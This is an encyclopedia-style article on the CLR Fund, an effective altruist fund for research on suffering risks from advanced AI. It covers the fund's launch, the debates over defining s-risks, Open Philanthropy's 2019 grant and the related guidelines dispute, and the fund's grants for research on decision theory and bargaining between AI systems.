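# The CLR Fund among effective altruist funders of AI risk work: its role and influence

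## Why a separate fund for suffering risks was set up in 2018

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research charity in London, runs the CLR Fund, a small fund that makes grants for work to prevent suffering on an enormous scale, above all suffering that advanced artificial intelligence might cause. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a Swiss charity, launched it in November 2018 as the EAF Fund. The fund grew out of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers.

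Many effective altruists are longtermists, who hold that improving the far future should be a leading moral priority because far more beings may live then than live now. Longtermists have mostly worried about existential risks, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Others in the movement start from suffering-focused ethics, which gives special weight to preventing suffering over creating happiness. They care at least as much about what a surviving civilisation would be like as about whether civilisation survives. They call a risk of suffering on an astronomical scale an s-risk.

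*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), a Center on Long-Term Risk paper by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor, argued for treating s-risks as a priority of their own. It compared reducing extinction risk to buying lottery tickets over all possible futures, a few utopian and some terrible. Whether the tickets are worth buying depends on a person's exchange rate, which is how much happiness they think makes up for a given amount of suffering. Someone with an exchange rate of 100 should want humanity to survive only if the future can be expected to hold more than 100 times as much happiness as suffering. Althaus and Gloor thought the ratio of future happiness to suffering was probably above one, perhaps well above, but they rejected the estimate of a million to one that some prominent effective altruists had given them in private.

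They suggested that so much suffering could come from an AI system indifferent to it, which might create vast numbers of sentient programs because they were useful. It could also come from conflict, in which one side might threaten to cause suffering to extort a compassionate opponent. Each scenario is speculative, and their argument relies on there being many of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk has since conceded in its *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that the worst s-risks appear much less likely than human extinction, which lowers the value of working on them for anyone who expects the future to be very good.

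### From the Foundational Research Institute to CLR

The organisation behind these ideas, now called the Center on Long-Term Risk, started as the Foundational Research Institute (FRI) in July 2013, five years before the fund. That month Brian Tomasik, an essayist on ethics who then worked at Microsoft, ran a Facebook poll to name the new institute, which was to research future suffering, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*. Volunteers did all its work in the first year, and in 2014 it spent $28,422, according to the accounts in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*.

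FRI was one of several projects at EAF and its Swiss predecessors. Another was Raising for Effective Giving (REG), which encouraged professional poker players to donate, starting in 2014. EAF moved its research staff to London and in March 2020 renamed FRI the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). An independent British charity took over CLR's operations at the end of 2021, and EAF stopped operating in 2025.

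By late 2018 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was handing over its community work in the German-speaking countries to others and turning towards research on suffering risks (s-risks). In its plans for 2019, EAF listed among its mistakes that it had been slow to adapt its fundraising to this change. Its approach suited established charities, but the opportunities it now rated highest were individual scholars, research groups and fairly unknown organisations. Few donors can find and vet a doctoral student with a promising idea about bargaining between AI systems, but a pooled fund lets them leave that to managers who can. EAF admitted that it did not know how many such opportunities existed outside the organisation.

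### The launch

Stefan Torges announced the fund on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, on 28 November 2018. The Effective Altruism Foundation said the fund's mission was to make the far future better by funding work against "the worst s-risks" that advanced AI might cause.

EAF sorted the research it hoped to fund into two tiers. Decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, came first in the upper tier. If several powerful AI systems coexist, how they make decisions may determine whether they cooperate or fight, and EAF considered conflict a plausible source of enormous harm. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, came next, with an unusual emphasis on what happens when that effort fails. EAF's example was the surrogate goal, an extra, harmless concern that designers give a system so that anyone who wants to threaten it will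 target that concern instead of its real goals. The upper tier also included AI governance and "macrostrategy", research into large questions whose answers could overturn the fund's priorities. The lower tier covered the theory and history of conflict, along with efforts to extend moral consideration to all sentient beings.

The fund held $68,638 on 27 November. EAF expected to give out between $400,000 and $1.5 million in the first year, so nearly all of the money still had to be raised. The top of that range was well above EAF's own 2019 budget of $925,000. EAF hoped to raise the money from individual effective altruists, poker professionals and perhaps a few other large donors. Its own reserves covered 18 months of spending, and it promised to consider "very strongly" passing them on to the fund if they ever exceeded 24 months.

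Three managers were to decide on grants by simple majority, at least every six months:

- Lukas Gloor, who set priorities at EAF and had helped to coin the term s-risk
- Brian Tomasik, who had helped to found FRI and still advised it
- Jonas Vollmer, EAF's co-executive director, with degrees in medicine and economics

EAF's board approved all three managers. There were few outside checks on their judgement because, as EAF acknowledged, so little academic work on s-risks existed that no senior scholar could judge how much good a proposal would do. The managers planned to consult experts on particular points and to fund mostly individuals and small groups. They also planned to try prizes, scholarships, calls for proposals and teaching buy-outs, in which a grant pays a university to release an academic from teaching. Two initial grants had already gone out.

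Tobias Baumann, Emery Cooper and Torges now decide by majority, as the original managers did. The rules in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *CLR Fund* bar them from making grants to CLR itself.

### How the mandate differed from the Long-Term Future Fund's

Longtermist donors already had the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It was part of EA Funds, a set of pooled funds that the Centre for Effective Altruism, a central organisation of the movement, had introduced in 2017. The LTFF had been given a new team only weeks before the separate fund was set up. The Centre's *Announcing new EA Funds management teams* said that the LTFF's managers were open to any cause that would improve the long-term future, but expected to favour research on existential risks and work to make advanced AI "robust and beneficial". Jonas Vollmer was one of the fund's two advisers.

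The LTFF had the wider mandate, and s-risk research could in principle fit within it. The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) told donors that both funds suited people who accepted longtermism and thought AI had a significant chance of profoundly shaping the future. It advised donors to choose the EAF Fund if they wanted to address s-risks from AI in particular and trusted EAF or the fund's managers. Donors might focus on s-risks because they held suffering-focused values, expected the future to go badly, or thought s-risks received too little attention. Only the first of these reasons is a moral view. In its appeal for its own work that winter, EAF ranked the neglect of s-risks above pessimism about the future as a reason to give.

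Commenters under the launch post questioned how separate the funds were. One asked whether the priority areas were specific to s-risks, since they looked applicable to much of AI risk. Vollmer agreed that they applied to much of AI risk. He wrote that the managers were most interested in researchers with questions specific to s-risks within those areas, but that he expected the research to help in other ways too. For example, work on decision theory might make mutually beneficial trade between AI systems more likely, and so increase the chance of the best outcomes as well as reduce the chance of the worst. He added that the fund might support established groups such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment organisation in Berkeley. Asked about coordination, he said the LTFF was the most important fund to coordinate with and that he could do so through his own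 double role.

The LTFF's next grants show the overlap. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) lists $95,500 paid out two days after the EAF Fund's launch, all but $20,000 of it for AI safety. The AI safety grants went to a summer school, a meeting of researchers, the non-profit Ought and MIRI, which received the most. The funds differed less in the fields they named than in the projects their managers would pick within them. When a reader asked what set EAF's research apart from other longtermist organisations' work, the answer was "just the philosophical focus", which in practice meant particular attention to conflict involving AI systems.

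### Ten billion happy lives for each unhappy one

The sharpest exchange under the launch post concerned extinction. The mission, as first published, was to address "worst-case risks (s-risks)" from AI, as though the two were the same. A commenter objected with an example from CLR's own literature, a future with 10^35 happy individuals and 10^25 unhappy ones. This future sounded "pretty amazing" to the commenter, but it counted as an s-risk because the term then covered any event that would bring about suffering far beyond all that had ever existed on Earth.

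Both reactions are understandable given the numbers. The unhappy population would be about a hundred trillion times the number of humans who have ever lived, which is roughly 10^11. Yet there would be ten billion happy individuals for each unhappy one, so a planet with today's human population would have, on average, less than one unhappy inhabitant. Suppose one unhappy life cancels out *w* happy ones. The value of the whole future is then 10^35 − *w* × 10^25, which is positive as long as *w* is below ten billion. Only someone who sets *w* higher than that, or who thinks no amount of happiness can make up for such suffering, would judge an empty universe to be better.

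The old definition set a threshold for the amount of suffering and left out happiness. This was harmless in a term for a class of events but alarming in a mission statement, because EAF also wanted to favour approaches to AI whose failures would be "comparatively benign". The commenter asked whether the fund regarded human extinction as benign compared with a future like this one.

One of the managers answered no, and added that the three disagreed. He himself held the view that worried the commenter, while Vollmer would consider the populated future vastly better. He wrote that this would not affect grants because the managers wanted to avoid anything "weakly positive on some plausible moral views and very negative on others". A project that made extinction more likely in order to prevent the 10^25 unhappy lives would fail that test, since most people would see it as giving up 10^35 good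 ones.

In a further reply, the writer argued that if a small part of an otherwise splendid future suffers from some problem, almost every moral view favours solving that problem in a targeted way, and very few favour removing the whole future. The writer accepted that shifting some probability from s-risks towards extinction sometimes seemed justified, but thought this should be reserved for futures that nearly everyone would call terrible, or for those that hold most of the suffering that suffering-focused people expect. They doubted that a future with ten billion times as many happy people as unhappy ones met either condition.

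These answers, given in a comment thread, were reassuring but relied on the managers' good faith. The announcement itself provided for a majority vote, so any two managers could outvote the third.

EAF reworded the mission to refer to "the worst s-risks", and CLR later redefined s-risks as risks of events that bring about suffering in "cosmically significant amounts". "Significant" here means significant relative to the expected future suffering that people's actions can affect. CLR wanted to reserve the term for the small share of scenarios that account for most expected suffering.

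A reader soon found a problem with the definition of an s-risk. If an event that would cause an immense amount of suffering, D, is 99.9999999 per cent certain to happen, the expected total of suffering already includes almost all of D. The event would then raise that total by only a billionth of D, so on that reading a near-certain catastrophe is not an s-risk. The definition works better if it compares the world in which the event happens with the world in which it does not, because the difference is then all of D.

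Even so, whether an event counts as an s-risk comes to depend on unrelated events. Suppose one event has a 10 per cent chance of causing 1 unit of suffering, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of causing 1,000 units. Total expected suffering is about 0.1 units, and the first event would cause ten times that. If new evidence raises the chance of the second event to one half, total expected suffering rises to about 500 units, and the first event would cause only a five-hundredth of that. The first event may then no longer count as an s-risk, though nothing about it has changed. The reader thought some people would find this unintuitive, but granted that it depended on one's perspective.

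The change also did not settle the original complaint. The definition still does not mention happiness, and whether 10^25 unhappy beings are "significant" now depends on how much worse other futures might be. The Center on Long-Term Risk put the new wording into its 2016 essay, last edited in August 2019, but left the old example a few lines below, in which the future with 10^35 happy individuals is still an s-risk.

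### A name that did not mention suffering

Another commenter welcomed the fund but thought the name "EAF Fund" gave outsiders no idea of its purpose, and suggested names such as "suffering reduction fund". EAF replied that a name had to be short and memorable. The team had seriously considered "S-risk Fund", but expected that name to make it harder to raise money from people who were unfamiliar with the movement's more advanced ideas, including poker professionals interested in the long-term future.

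The commenter thought this made matters worse, because donors who did not understand the fund's basic goal had no clear reason to choose it over another. They might be giving because the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) was well connected among poker players. This concern had some basis. That December's matching campaign for the fund still used an earlier name, the "REG Fund", after EAF's poker charity, REG. Poker donors also had no firm commitment to the far future. Of the more than $14 million that REG has raised since 2014, EAF classes over $6 million as going to global poverty and over $3.5 million to risks from emerging technologies.

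EAF answered that it always told donors the fund was for reducing suffering in the long-term future. It added that the LTFF drew heavily on the "astronomical waste" argument, which holds that failing to settle space would forgo an immense number of good lives. Poker players did not understand that argument either, EAF said, and might not agree with it. EAF thought nobody should deceive donors into supporting something they would reject. But where donors had no informed opinion, for instance on population ethics, it thought it was fine to fill in the details with a plausible view that a significant part of the community held. The commenter accepted that no one was misleading anybody but still wanted a clearer name. EAF was willing to change the name if someone suggested a good one.

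The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) worked with members of the community to list more than 600 ideas for a new name before settling on "Center on Long-Term Risk", which leaves out the word "suffering". EAF's *EAF/FRI are now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR)* (2020) explains that academics tended to associate the word with direct charity or activism on present-day causes, so EAF moved it to the tagline and the mission statement.

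## Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant and the dispute over suffering-focused funding

In July 2019, eight months after the fund's launch, Open Philanthropy awarded the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) $1 million over two years. Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in 2025, was the largest funder linked to effective altruism. Its main backers were Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. At $500,000 a year, the grant would pay for about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000.

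Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but that work so speculative and so focused on suffering needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It had felt ambivalent about EAF's work as a whole, though it liked some projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and others in the field to emphasise "shared objectives between different value systems". These are goals that people can support whether or not they prioritise suffering, such as preventing a war between AI systems.

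Open Philanthropy wrote that the grant supported "some aspects" of EAF's research and general operations, while EAF told its supporters that December that the grant also supported grantmaking. Both descriptions could be accurate if "grantmaking" meant staff time, since EAF had been trying to hire an analyst to work on grants. The EAF Fund already held $600,000 that it had not managed to give away, and neither organisation said that Open Philanthropy's money went into the fund.

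### Two sets of guidelines

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, then Open Philanthropy's programme officer for effective altruism, was one of the grant's two investigators. In the months before the award, he and EAF's managers each wrote guidelines on how to discuss the far future in public. EAF drafted its version in March 2019, and Beckstead wrote his in response.

EAF addressed people who want to reduce suffering in the long-term future. In *EAF’s Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) worried that readers might try to bring about human extinction if they came to hold three beliefs: that the future will probably contain more bad than good, that people should maximise expected value by their own lights whatever everyone else thinks, and that people should act on their explicit beliefs even when doing so is unconventional. EAF proposed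 to promote pessimism about the future less, because it already argued against acting alone in this way and regarded taking ideas seriously as a core part of effective altruism.

EAF encouraged writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It asked those who still wanted to discuss the deeper questions to go "beyond academic norms" and include some of the best arguments against their own position. It also asked them to promote compromise and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The advice covered personal blogs, social media, talks, books and scholarly publications, but researchers could still circulate riskier material privately. EAF told writers to choose honesty over cooperation if the two conflicted.

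Beckstead (2019) wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* mainly for organisations that worry about extinction. He asked them to acknowledge that humanity might survive and still have a deeply flawed future, perhaps one with great suffering. He also asked them not to give the impression that longtermism is only about preventing extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that it is very valuable for many flourishing generations to exist. He asked writers to discuss ways to mitigate astronomical harms where the audience was receptive, and put this request in bold because it mattered especially to EAF. He suggested that anyone writing a foundational work on longtermism ask Jonas Vollmer or Lukas Gloor, both managers of the EAF Fund, for comments.

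Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: Open Philanthropy, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the careers charity 80,000 Hours and the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. So did Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill, Toby Ord and Carl Shulman, who had all written influential work on the long-term future. EAF named no endorsers for its own guidelines.

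Both documents contained nearly the same passage declaring violence in the name of doing good unacceptable, and EAF credited Beckstead with the accompanying examples. The rule covered robbing a bank at gunpoint for a noble cause but not lying to donors, because lying is not violent. Beckstead added that many acts outside the rule were still wrong.

Neither document was meant for publication at first. Anyone who wanted to pass one on had to ask permission.

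### What Knutsson documented and what he inferred

On 16 October 2019, Simon Knutsson (2019) made the arrangement public in a long essay. He was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University and had worked as a researcher at FRI, EAF's research arm. He made several other complaints about effective altruism, including one-sided reading lists, but called the grant and the guidelines perhaps his most important example.

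He had messages to support his account of the timing. On 18 July 2019, the same month Open Philanthropy made the grant, Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two executive directors, sent him both sets of guidelines and described them as a "coordinated effort". Torges wrote that EAF would "promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent" as a result. Torges thought this worthwhile because more widely read authors would take EAF's perspective into account. EAF had already commented on important material from 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF held in May.

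On 26 July Torges asked Knutsson whether he had considered changing the title or abstract of his paper "The World Destruction Argument", which a journal had already accepted. Critics often object to negative utilitarianism, the view that only reducing suffering matters, because it seems to favour destroying the world. The paper argued that classical utilitarianism faces a similar objection, because it seems to favour killing everyone if happier beings could replace them. Knutsson refused to change either, and Torges did not press the matter. Three days later Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website.

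Two other things troubled Knutsson. Vollmer told him that he might have discouraged someone from posting a question about the paper on the EA Forum if the question had used the phrase "world destruction". Torges contacted a philosophy professor after hearing that the professor would argue in a seminar that extinction might be good overall. Knutsson did not know what Torges had said, and accepted that a warning about violent extremists would have been fine.

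Knutsson then asked both organisations whether the grant had depended on the guidelines. According to correspondence that Knutsson (2019) put online in November, Open Philanthropy replied that it had nothing to add to its grant page. Two days later, Knutsson (2019) reported that Torges had first said he could not share more and then that EAF did not want to engage with Knutsson on the issue. Knutsson summarised the replies from both organisations because he did not have permission to quote them.

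Other parts of Knutsson's case depend on conversations for which he gave no record. He gathered from an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant without the guidelines. He also understood from Torges that the guidelines bound everyone EAF or FRI employed or funded. If that is right, they covered EAF Fund grantees. EAF's text only "encouraged" writers to follow them, but Knutsson recalled hearing that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

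EAF's own statements make it reasonable to think that the guidelines helped it get the money. Vollmer, Torges and their colleagues listed "increased access to large donors" among the benefits of cooperation. In its review of 2019, EAF wrote that it expected the guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave Open Philanthropy's grant as an example. These statements don't show that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant. A funder might well prefer a grantee that had just addressed its main worry, even if the funder had demanded nothing.

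Knutsson also thought that Beckstead and several of the endorsers might be using money to suppress rivals to their own ethics. He did not believe that fear of violence was the whole explanation, because they had themselves promoted views close to utilitarianism, which can also justify killing. Beckstead had, however, applied the worry to his own side, warning that naive consequentialism could lead to "direct real-world harm" and asking existential-risk writers to counter it with ideas such as moral uncertainty. EAF asked its readers to say less about how bad the future could be, but Beckstead did not ask existential-risk writers to say less about how good it could be.

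The reaction to Knutsson's essay on the EA Forum was mostly hostile. In the thread *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them*, Peter Hurford called it "very reasonable" to have guidelines against encouraging people to end the world. He criticised Knutsson for making almost no attempt to verify his claims or hear from those he accused. Another commenter objected to publishing confidential correspondence, and a third thought a shorter, better-researched piece on the same themes could have been valuable. An anonymous account defended Knutsson, mainly on the reading lists and other parts of the essay unrelated to the grant.

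Knutsson conceded that it was fair to object that he should have done the job properly or not at all. He said that he lacked the time, did not expect honest answers and feared for his safety. These reasons do not strengthen his inferences, but the dated messages and the texts of the guidelines do not depend on his judgement. He also wrote that he did not mean to attribute malice to anyone at EAF.

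### Whether the bargain was lopsided

EAF defended the guidelines partly with arguments that a pessimist about the future could accept. Its managers argued that any attempt to cause extinction would very probably fail or backfire, and so might add to suffering. They also argued that it would discredit everyone who worked on s-risks and shut them out of AI alignment research. EAF knew of no case of such aggression, so the guidelines were a precaution, and they burdened people who had no violent intentions.

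EAF could also cite the May retreat as a benefit. It brought together 21 researchers from DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading groups to discuss how to prevent bad outcomes from AI. EAF believed its work had received less attention than it could have because people worried about extinction and people worried about suffering had rarely collaborated before 2018.

In December 2019 EAF published the guidelines, agreeing with community members who wanted them to be public. It listed its handling of them among the year's mistakes, saying that it had not asked for feedback systematically enough, that some people in its network were unhappy with the result, and that it should have released the full text sooner. The published wording was slightly softer than before. EAF had told writers in its September summary to focus on practical measures against s-risks and not on how bad the future might be, but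 now it only asked them to "consider" doing this.

A commenter under EAF's announcement thought the trade was unequal because an ordinary longtermist could easily mention astronomical suffering, which almost everyone already regards as terrible, while EAF's side had to present arguments against its own moral views. The commenter asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned any of those views, such as the procreation asymmetry, which holds that there is a reason not to create a miserable life but no comparable reason to create a happy one.

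Vollmer answered that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and ideas that mattered to the other side, while letting authors represent their own views honestly. He thought balanced arguments would win over more people in effective altruism anyway, and said most of the feedback had been positive. The commenter still thought the two sides treated each other's concerns differently, but allowed that the difference might be fair.

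The texts support the commenter on moral philosophy. Beckstead asked writers to state the assumption that creating happy lives is valuable, but did not ask them to give the best arguments against it. EAF asked its readers for the best arguments against their views and suggested Beckstead's dissertation as a source. EAF got more on practical priorities, since some of the most prominent longtermist organisations had agreed to treat bad futures as a serious possibility.

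The commenter also asked whether people could still argue against working on extinction risk, or for voluntary extinction, if they did so honestly and civilly. Vollmer answered briefly, saying "sure, that seems fine" and that it "might inspire riskier content", depending on the framing. This left much to the judgement of whoever applied the guidelines.

EAF had promised to reassess the arrangement at the end of 2020. By then FRI had become the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), whose staff postponed the review by a few months in *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. According to *CLR's Annual Report 2021*, they extended their commitment to at least the end of 2022, beyond the two years of the original grant, after talking to Open Philanthropy's staff, and planned a more thorough review for 2022.

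### Arguments for and against funding the work

The dispute over the guidelines was about how to discuss suffering-focused work, not whether to fund it. The usual argument for funding it starts from the claim that it is neglected. In *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, the Center on Long-Term Risk complains that discussions of humanity's future tend to focus on extinction and utopia. If few people have studied the possibilities in between, the best projects may still be unfunded. The stakes could be especially large if many future beings are digital minds, though the Center concedes that it is controversial whether such minds could suffer.

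But more grants solve only a shortage of money, and a field can also lack people and ideas. At the end of 2019 EAF advised donors to give to EAF itself rather than the EAF Fund, because the fund could not absorb much more money. This was partly a staffing problem, since EAF had failed to fill its grants analyst post. A year later, however, the Center on Long-Term Risk reported that general application rounds had not been very valuable so far. The field's neglect was a better reason to train researchers than to enlarge the fund.

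Population ethics, the study of how to value the existence of possible people, causes a deeper disagreement. For donors who think a happy life adds great value, spending on s-risks usually leaves less money for preventing extinction. EAF's managers conceded in the guidelines that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering expect the long-term future to be very positive. They wrote that the best case for their work therefore relied on "fairly strong normative assumptions" or on neglect.

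Knutsson later tried to argue about the trade-off without assuming a particular moral theory. In *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, an article in the *Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies*, he concluded that efforts to prevent extinction should be limited to those that reduce s-risks, or at least do not increase them. This has some appeal as a rule against gambling with other people's suffering. But taken literally, it would forbid a measure that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points if it also raised the chance of an s-risk by one in a billion. It might even rule out most efforts to prevent extinction, because a surviving civilisation can go on to cause suffering. People who value future happiness have little reason to accept such a strict limit.

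Open Philanthropy responded to the disagreement by looking for work that both sides wanted. Research on how AI systems could avoid conflict fits that description well, and a funder can support it without first settling population ethics. Under this approach, projects with only suffering-focused supporters get nothing, however good those supporters consider them. EAF had already moved in this direction. Over the previous four years, in response to feedback from other longtermists, it had decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research, which it considered more pressing anyway.

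The work could also make things worse, a danger Open Philanthropy had raised in describing its grant. In 2021, CLR's staff discussed at length whether attempts to shape the far future could cause large unintended harms. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021* mentions "potential backfire risks from our work" as a subject on which they had developed more considered views. They thought that merely drawing attention to s-risks might be harmful.

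Work to prevent extinction could also backfire by preserving a future that turns out to be terrible. One forum commenter argued that influential organisations' reluctance to discuss bad futures, which the guidelines reinforced, could lead people to underestimate this danger. Another reader at first dismissed Knutsson's essay as unconvincing but later thought it contained some acceptable evidence of such a bias, along with much exaggeration.

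Caution also makes it harder to tell whether the research is good. Nobody can observe whether a paper has prevented a catastrophe that might otherwise happen decades later, and the same is true of most work on extinction. Donors have to rely on more immediate evidence, such as what other experts think of the research. CLR could offer a little of this. It published twelve research reports in 2021, and two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted one of its papers. Participants rated its introductory seminars at 4.7 and 4.8 out of 5, though these ratings measure how much they liked the seminars, not whether the ideas were right.

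Much of the other research remained unpublished because of worry about drawing attention to s-risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk admitted that this made it hard to review its progress in public, and that it had no systematic evaluation of its research, "especially from external peers". It had planned to get outside experts' views in 2021 but lacked the capacity.

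## What the fund paid for and what its grantees went on to do

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) first invited applications to the fund in the summer of 2019, when about $800,000 was available. The fund's managers made six grants totaling $221,306 and left about $600,000 unspent.

The vacant grants analyst post was partly to blame. EAF made two job offers that year for analysts in grantmaking and operations, but one candidate declined and the other appointment failed within months. Strong applications also seem to have been scarce. EAF expected the round to suit people who already knew its work and priorities, of whom there were few. The managers seem to have lowered their standards, judging by their notes on each grant, which the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) publishes. They gave $39,200 to the Wild Animal Initiative, which studies wild animal welfare, partly because the fund had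 so much money. They did not believe such research served the fund's main priorities. They might also have rejected Jaime Sevilla, a young researcher, if his draft paper on quantum computing had not impressed them.

EAF's advice that December to give to EAF instead of the fund was therefore reasonable, though EAF stood to gain from it.

### Kinds of grant

The fund's list runs to 46 grants between September 2018 and March 2026, in four categories.

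| Kind | Number | Largest | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 25 | University of Michigan, $251,060 | Anders Cairns Woodruff, $1,300 |
| Study | 12 | Johannes Treutlein, $144,579 | Julia Karbing, £10,355 |
| Career support | 5 | Anonymous, $7,200 | Miranda Zhang, $4,900 |
| Teaching buy-out | 4 | Arif Ahmed, $81,503 | Gary O'Brien, £8,000 |

Most research grants paid one person to work on one question for a few months or a year. Some people received several grants. Timothy Chan received $6,393 to spend four months in Beijing, then $85,144 for a master's degree in computer science, then £9,000 for a joint project testing AI models for punitive behaviour. Samuel Martin's three-month project on how conflict between AI systems could lead to catastrophe grew to fifteen months, and he later received another £26,000. By the end of 2021 he had published three forum posts on AI takeover.

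The managers explained nearly all their decisions up to the end of 2021, often candidly. The list gives only a one-line description of each later grant.

### Four decisions and the reasons for them

Arif Ahmed, a philosopher at Cambridge, received £66,000 in October 2019 to spend a year working on evidential decision theory instead of teaching. Under this theory, an agent should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out. Under its main rival, causal decision theory, the agent should consider only what the act brings about. Suppose two copies of the same AI system can't influence each other and must each decide whether to cooperate. A causal reasoner may refuse because its choice won't change what the copy does, while an evidential reasoner cooperates because identical programs will almost certainly choose alike.

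The managers hoped that a better understanding of such cases would eventually help competing AI systems to cooperate. They were unsure whether the work would ever apply to AI safety, but they trusted Ahmed's record and wanted experience making grants to academics. Ahmed published two articles on the theory in the journal *Mind* in 2020, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*. Philosophy journals often take a long time to publish articles, so he may well have started on them before the grant.

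The fund paid for Johannes Treutlein's master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto, where he planned to study how several learning systems behave together. The managers awarded $95,596 in June 2020 and topped it up twice, first because the pandemic delayed his course and then because he took longer to finish. They admired his work on decision theory and his decision to leave a successful music career for research that might do more good. They expected him to contribute to s-risk research occasionally rather than make it his main subject. He did so before finishing the degree, as a co-author of CLR's 2021 NeurIPS workshop paper. He also worked with Caspar Oesterheld, another grantee, on a 2023 NeurIPS paper about cooperation between similar agents.

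The managers were much less sure about a team of four who wanted $75,000 to model races to build AI. The team planned to extend an existing model, "Racing to the Precipice", by simulating many separate actors. One reviewer was tentatively negative and thought the team needed more research experience. Another doubted that anyone could yet learn much about AI races from such simulations. The managers also felt that the team had often asked for criticism but had used it less than other grantees had. They gave $20,000 and encouraged the team to consider other research. They described the money as an investment in the applicants' careers rather than the project, though some thought their pessimism might be mistaken.

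In October 2021 the fund made its largest grant, $251,060 over two years, to Michael Wellman's group at the University of Michigan. The managers disagreed about the merit of this research but decided it was "a bet worth taking". They hoped it would get researchers who train multiple AI systems together to pay attention to bargaining problems, and that it would produce tools for others to use.

Wellman's method, empirical game-theoretic analysis, deals with games too large to write down in full. Researchers simulate play between a few strategies, build a simplified model of the game from the results and find an equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. They then train a new strategy to do as well as possible against that equilibrium, add it to the model and repeat.

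The clearest evidence of where the money went is in *Policy Abstraction and Nash Refinement in Tree-Exploiting PSRO* (2025), in which Konicki, Chakraborty and Wellman thank EAF for a grant. One of their two test games is a negotiation over a pool of items that two players value differently. Each player has a private fallback if the talks fail and can choose to reveal whether it is worth a lot or a little. At each turn a player accepts the other's offer, walks away or makes a new offer, and delay can reduce what both receive. Their method approached equilibrium faster when they used a stricter kind of equilibrium that excludes threats a player would not carry out.

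That fits what the managers wanted, and the code is public. *Computing Perfect Bayesian Equilibria, with Application to Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2026) uses the bargaining game again, but some of the same researchers wrote it, so it is weak evidence of use by others. A member of the Michigan group has since shared in a $347,424 grant from the Cooperative AI Foundation and in $150,000 from the university's programme with OpenAI for a project on negotiating agents.

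### Money for former colleagues

Treutlein, Tobias Pulver and Kaj Sotala had all worked for CLR. Pulver received $65,397 for a master's degree in Zurich, and Sotala received $50,083 for research on the mind as a collection of interacting agents. The fund's managers disclosed these ties. Two of the three managers had worked with both Treutlein and Pulver, and the managers pointed out that the third also supported both grants. They also said that grants within their own network were especially cost-effective because they already knew the applicants, and that they were spending time getting to know other people.

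This defence is somewhat persuasive because, according to EAF, the field had no senior scholar who could judge the proposals. But people who have enjoyed working with someone may also overrate them, and the third manager presumably relied in part on the other two. Sotala's case is odder because the managers thought his research was only indirectly relevant to s-risks. They preferred giving him a grant to hiring him because his work differed from CLR's priorities.

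They did not mention a conflict of interest when explaining Oesterheld's $100,000 grant for doctoral study in 2021, although he too was a former colleague. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* says he worked there in 2016. The four former staff members received about $360,000 in total.

The fund cannot make grants to CLR or its affiliated projects, but its managers are not independent of CLR. At the end of 2021, two of the four managers, Tobias Baumann and Chi Nguyen, sat on CLR's board, and the other two, Emery Cooper and Stefan Torges, worked there. In 2024 the fund paid Niels Warncke £3,200 and Dylan Xu $3,000 to work with CLR staff before they joined CLR as fellows. The grants complied with the ban because the money went to individuals, but CLR gained two collaborators. The sums were small and both men might have struggled to work unpaid, but an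 outside manager would have made these decisions easier to trust.

### From commitment races to safe Pareto improvements

In November 2018 the fund gave one of its first grants, $27,450, to Daniel Kokotajlo, a doctoral student in philosophy at the University of North Carolina. The grant was meant to free him from teaching for a year, which the managers expected to double his research time. He was studying whether AI systems might influence each other's decisions without causal contact. In 2019 he described the "commitment races" problem, in which everyone has a strong reason to make binding commitments before anyone else does, and the result may be disaster for all of them. CLR hired him in 2020. He moved to OpenAI in early 2022 and became best known for forecasting AI progress, including the *AI 2027* scenario, rather than for the subject of his grant.

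Several later grantees have worked on safe Pareto improvements, a possible remedy for such races. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, by DiGiovanni, gives an example in which two AI systems can each bind a successor to demand 60 per cent of some resource. If both do so before either can check what the other has done, their demands add up to 120 per cent and neither can back down. The agenda describes a safe Pareto improvement as a change to how the parties bargain that makes all of them better off whatever strategies they started with. It makes conflict less damaging without making either side a stronger bargainer.

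In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) describe two countries that both claim a sea passage opening up as the ice melts. Each can announce its claim or send its navy. If only one sends its navy, it wins the disputed water, but if both do, they go to war. If each expects the other to give way, no fixed compromise will satisfy both.

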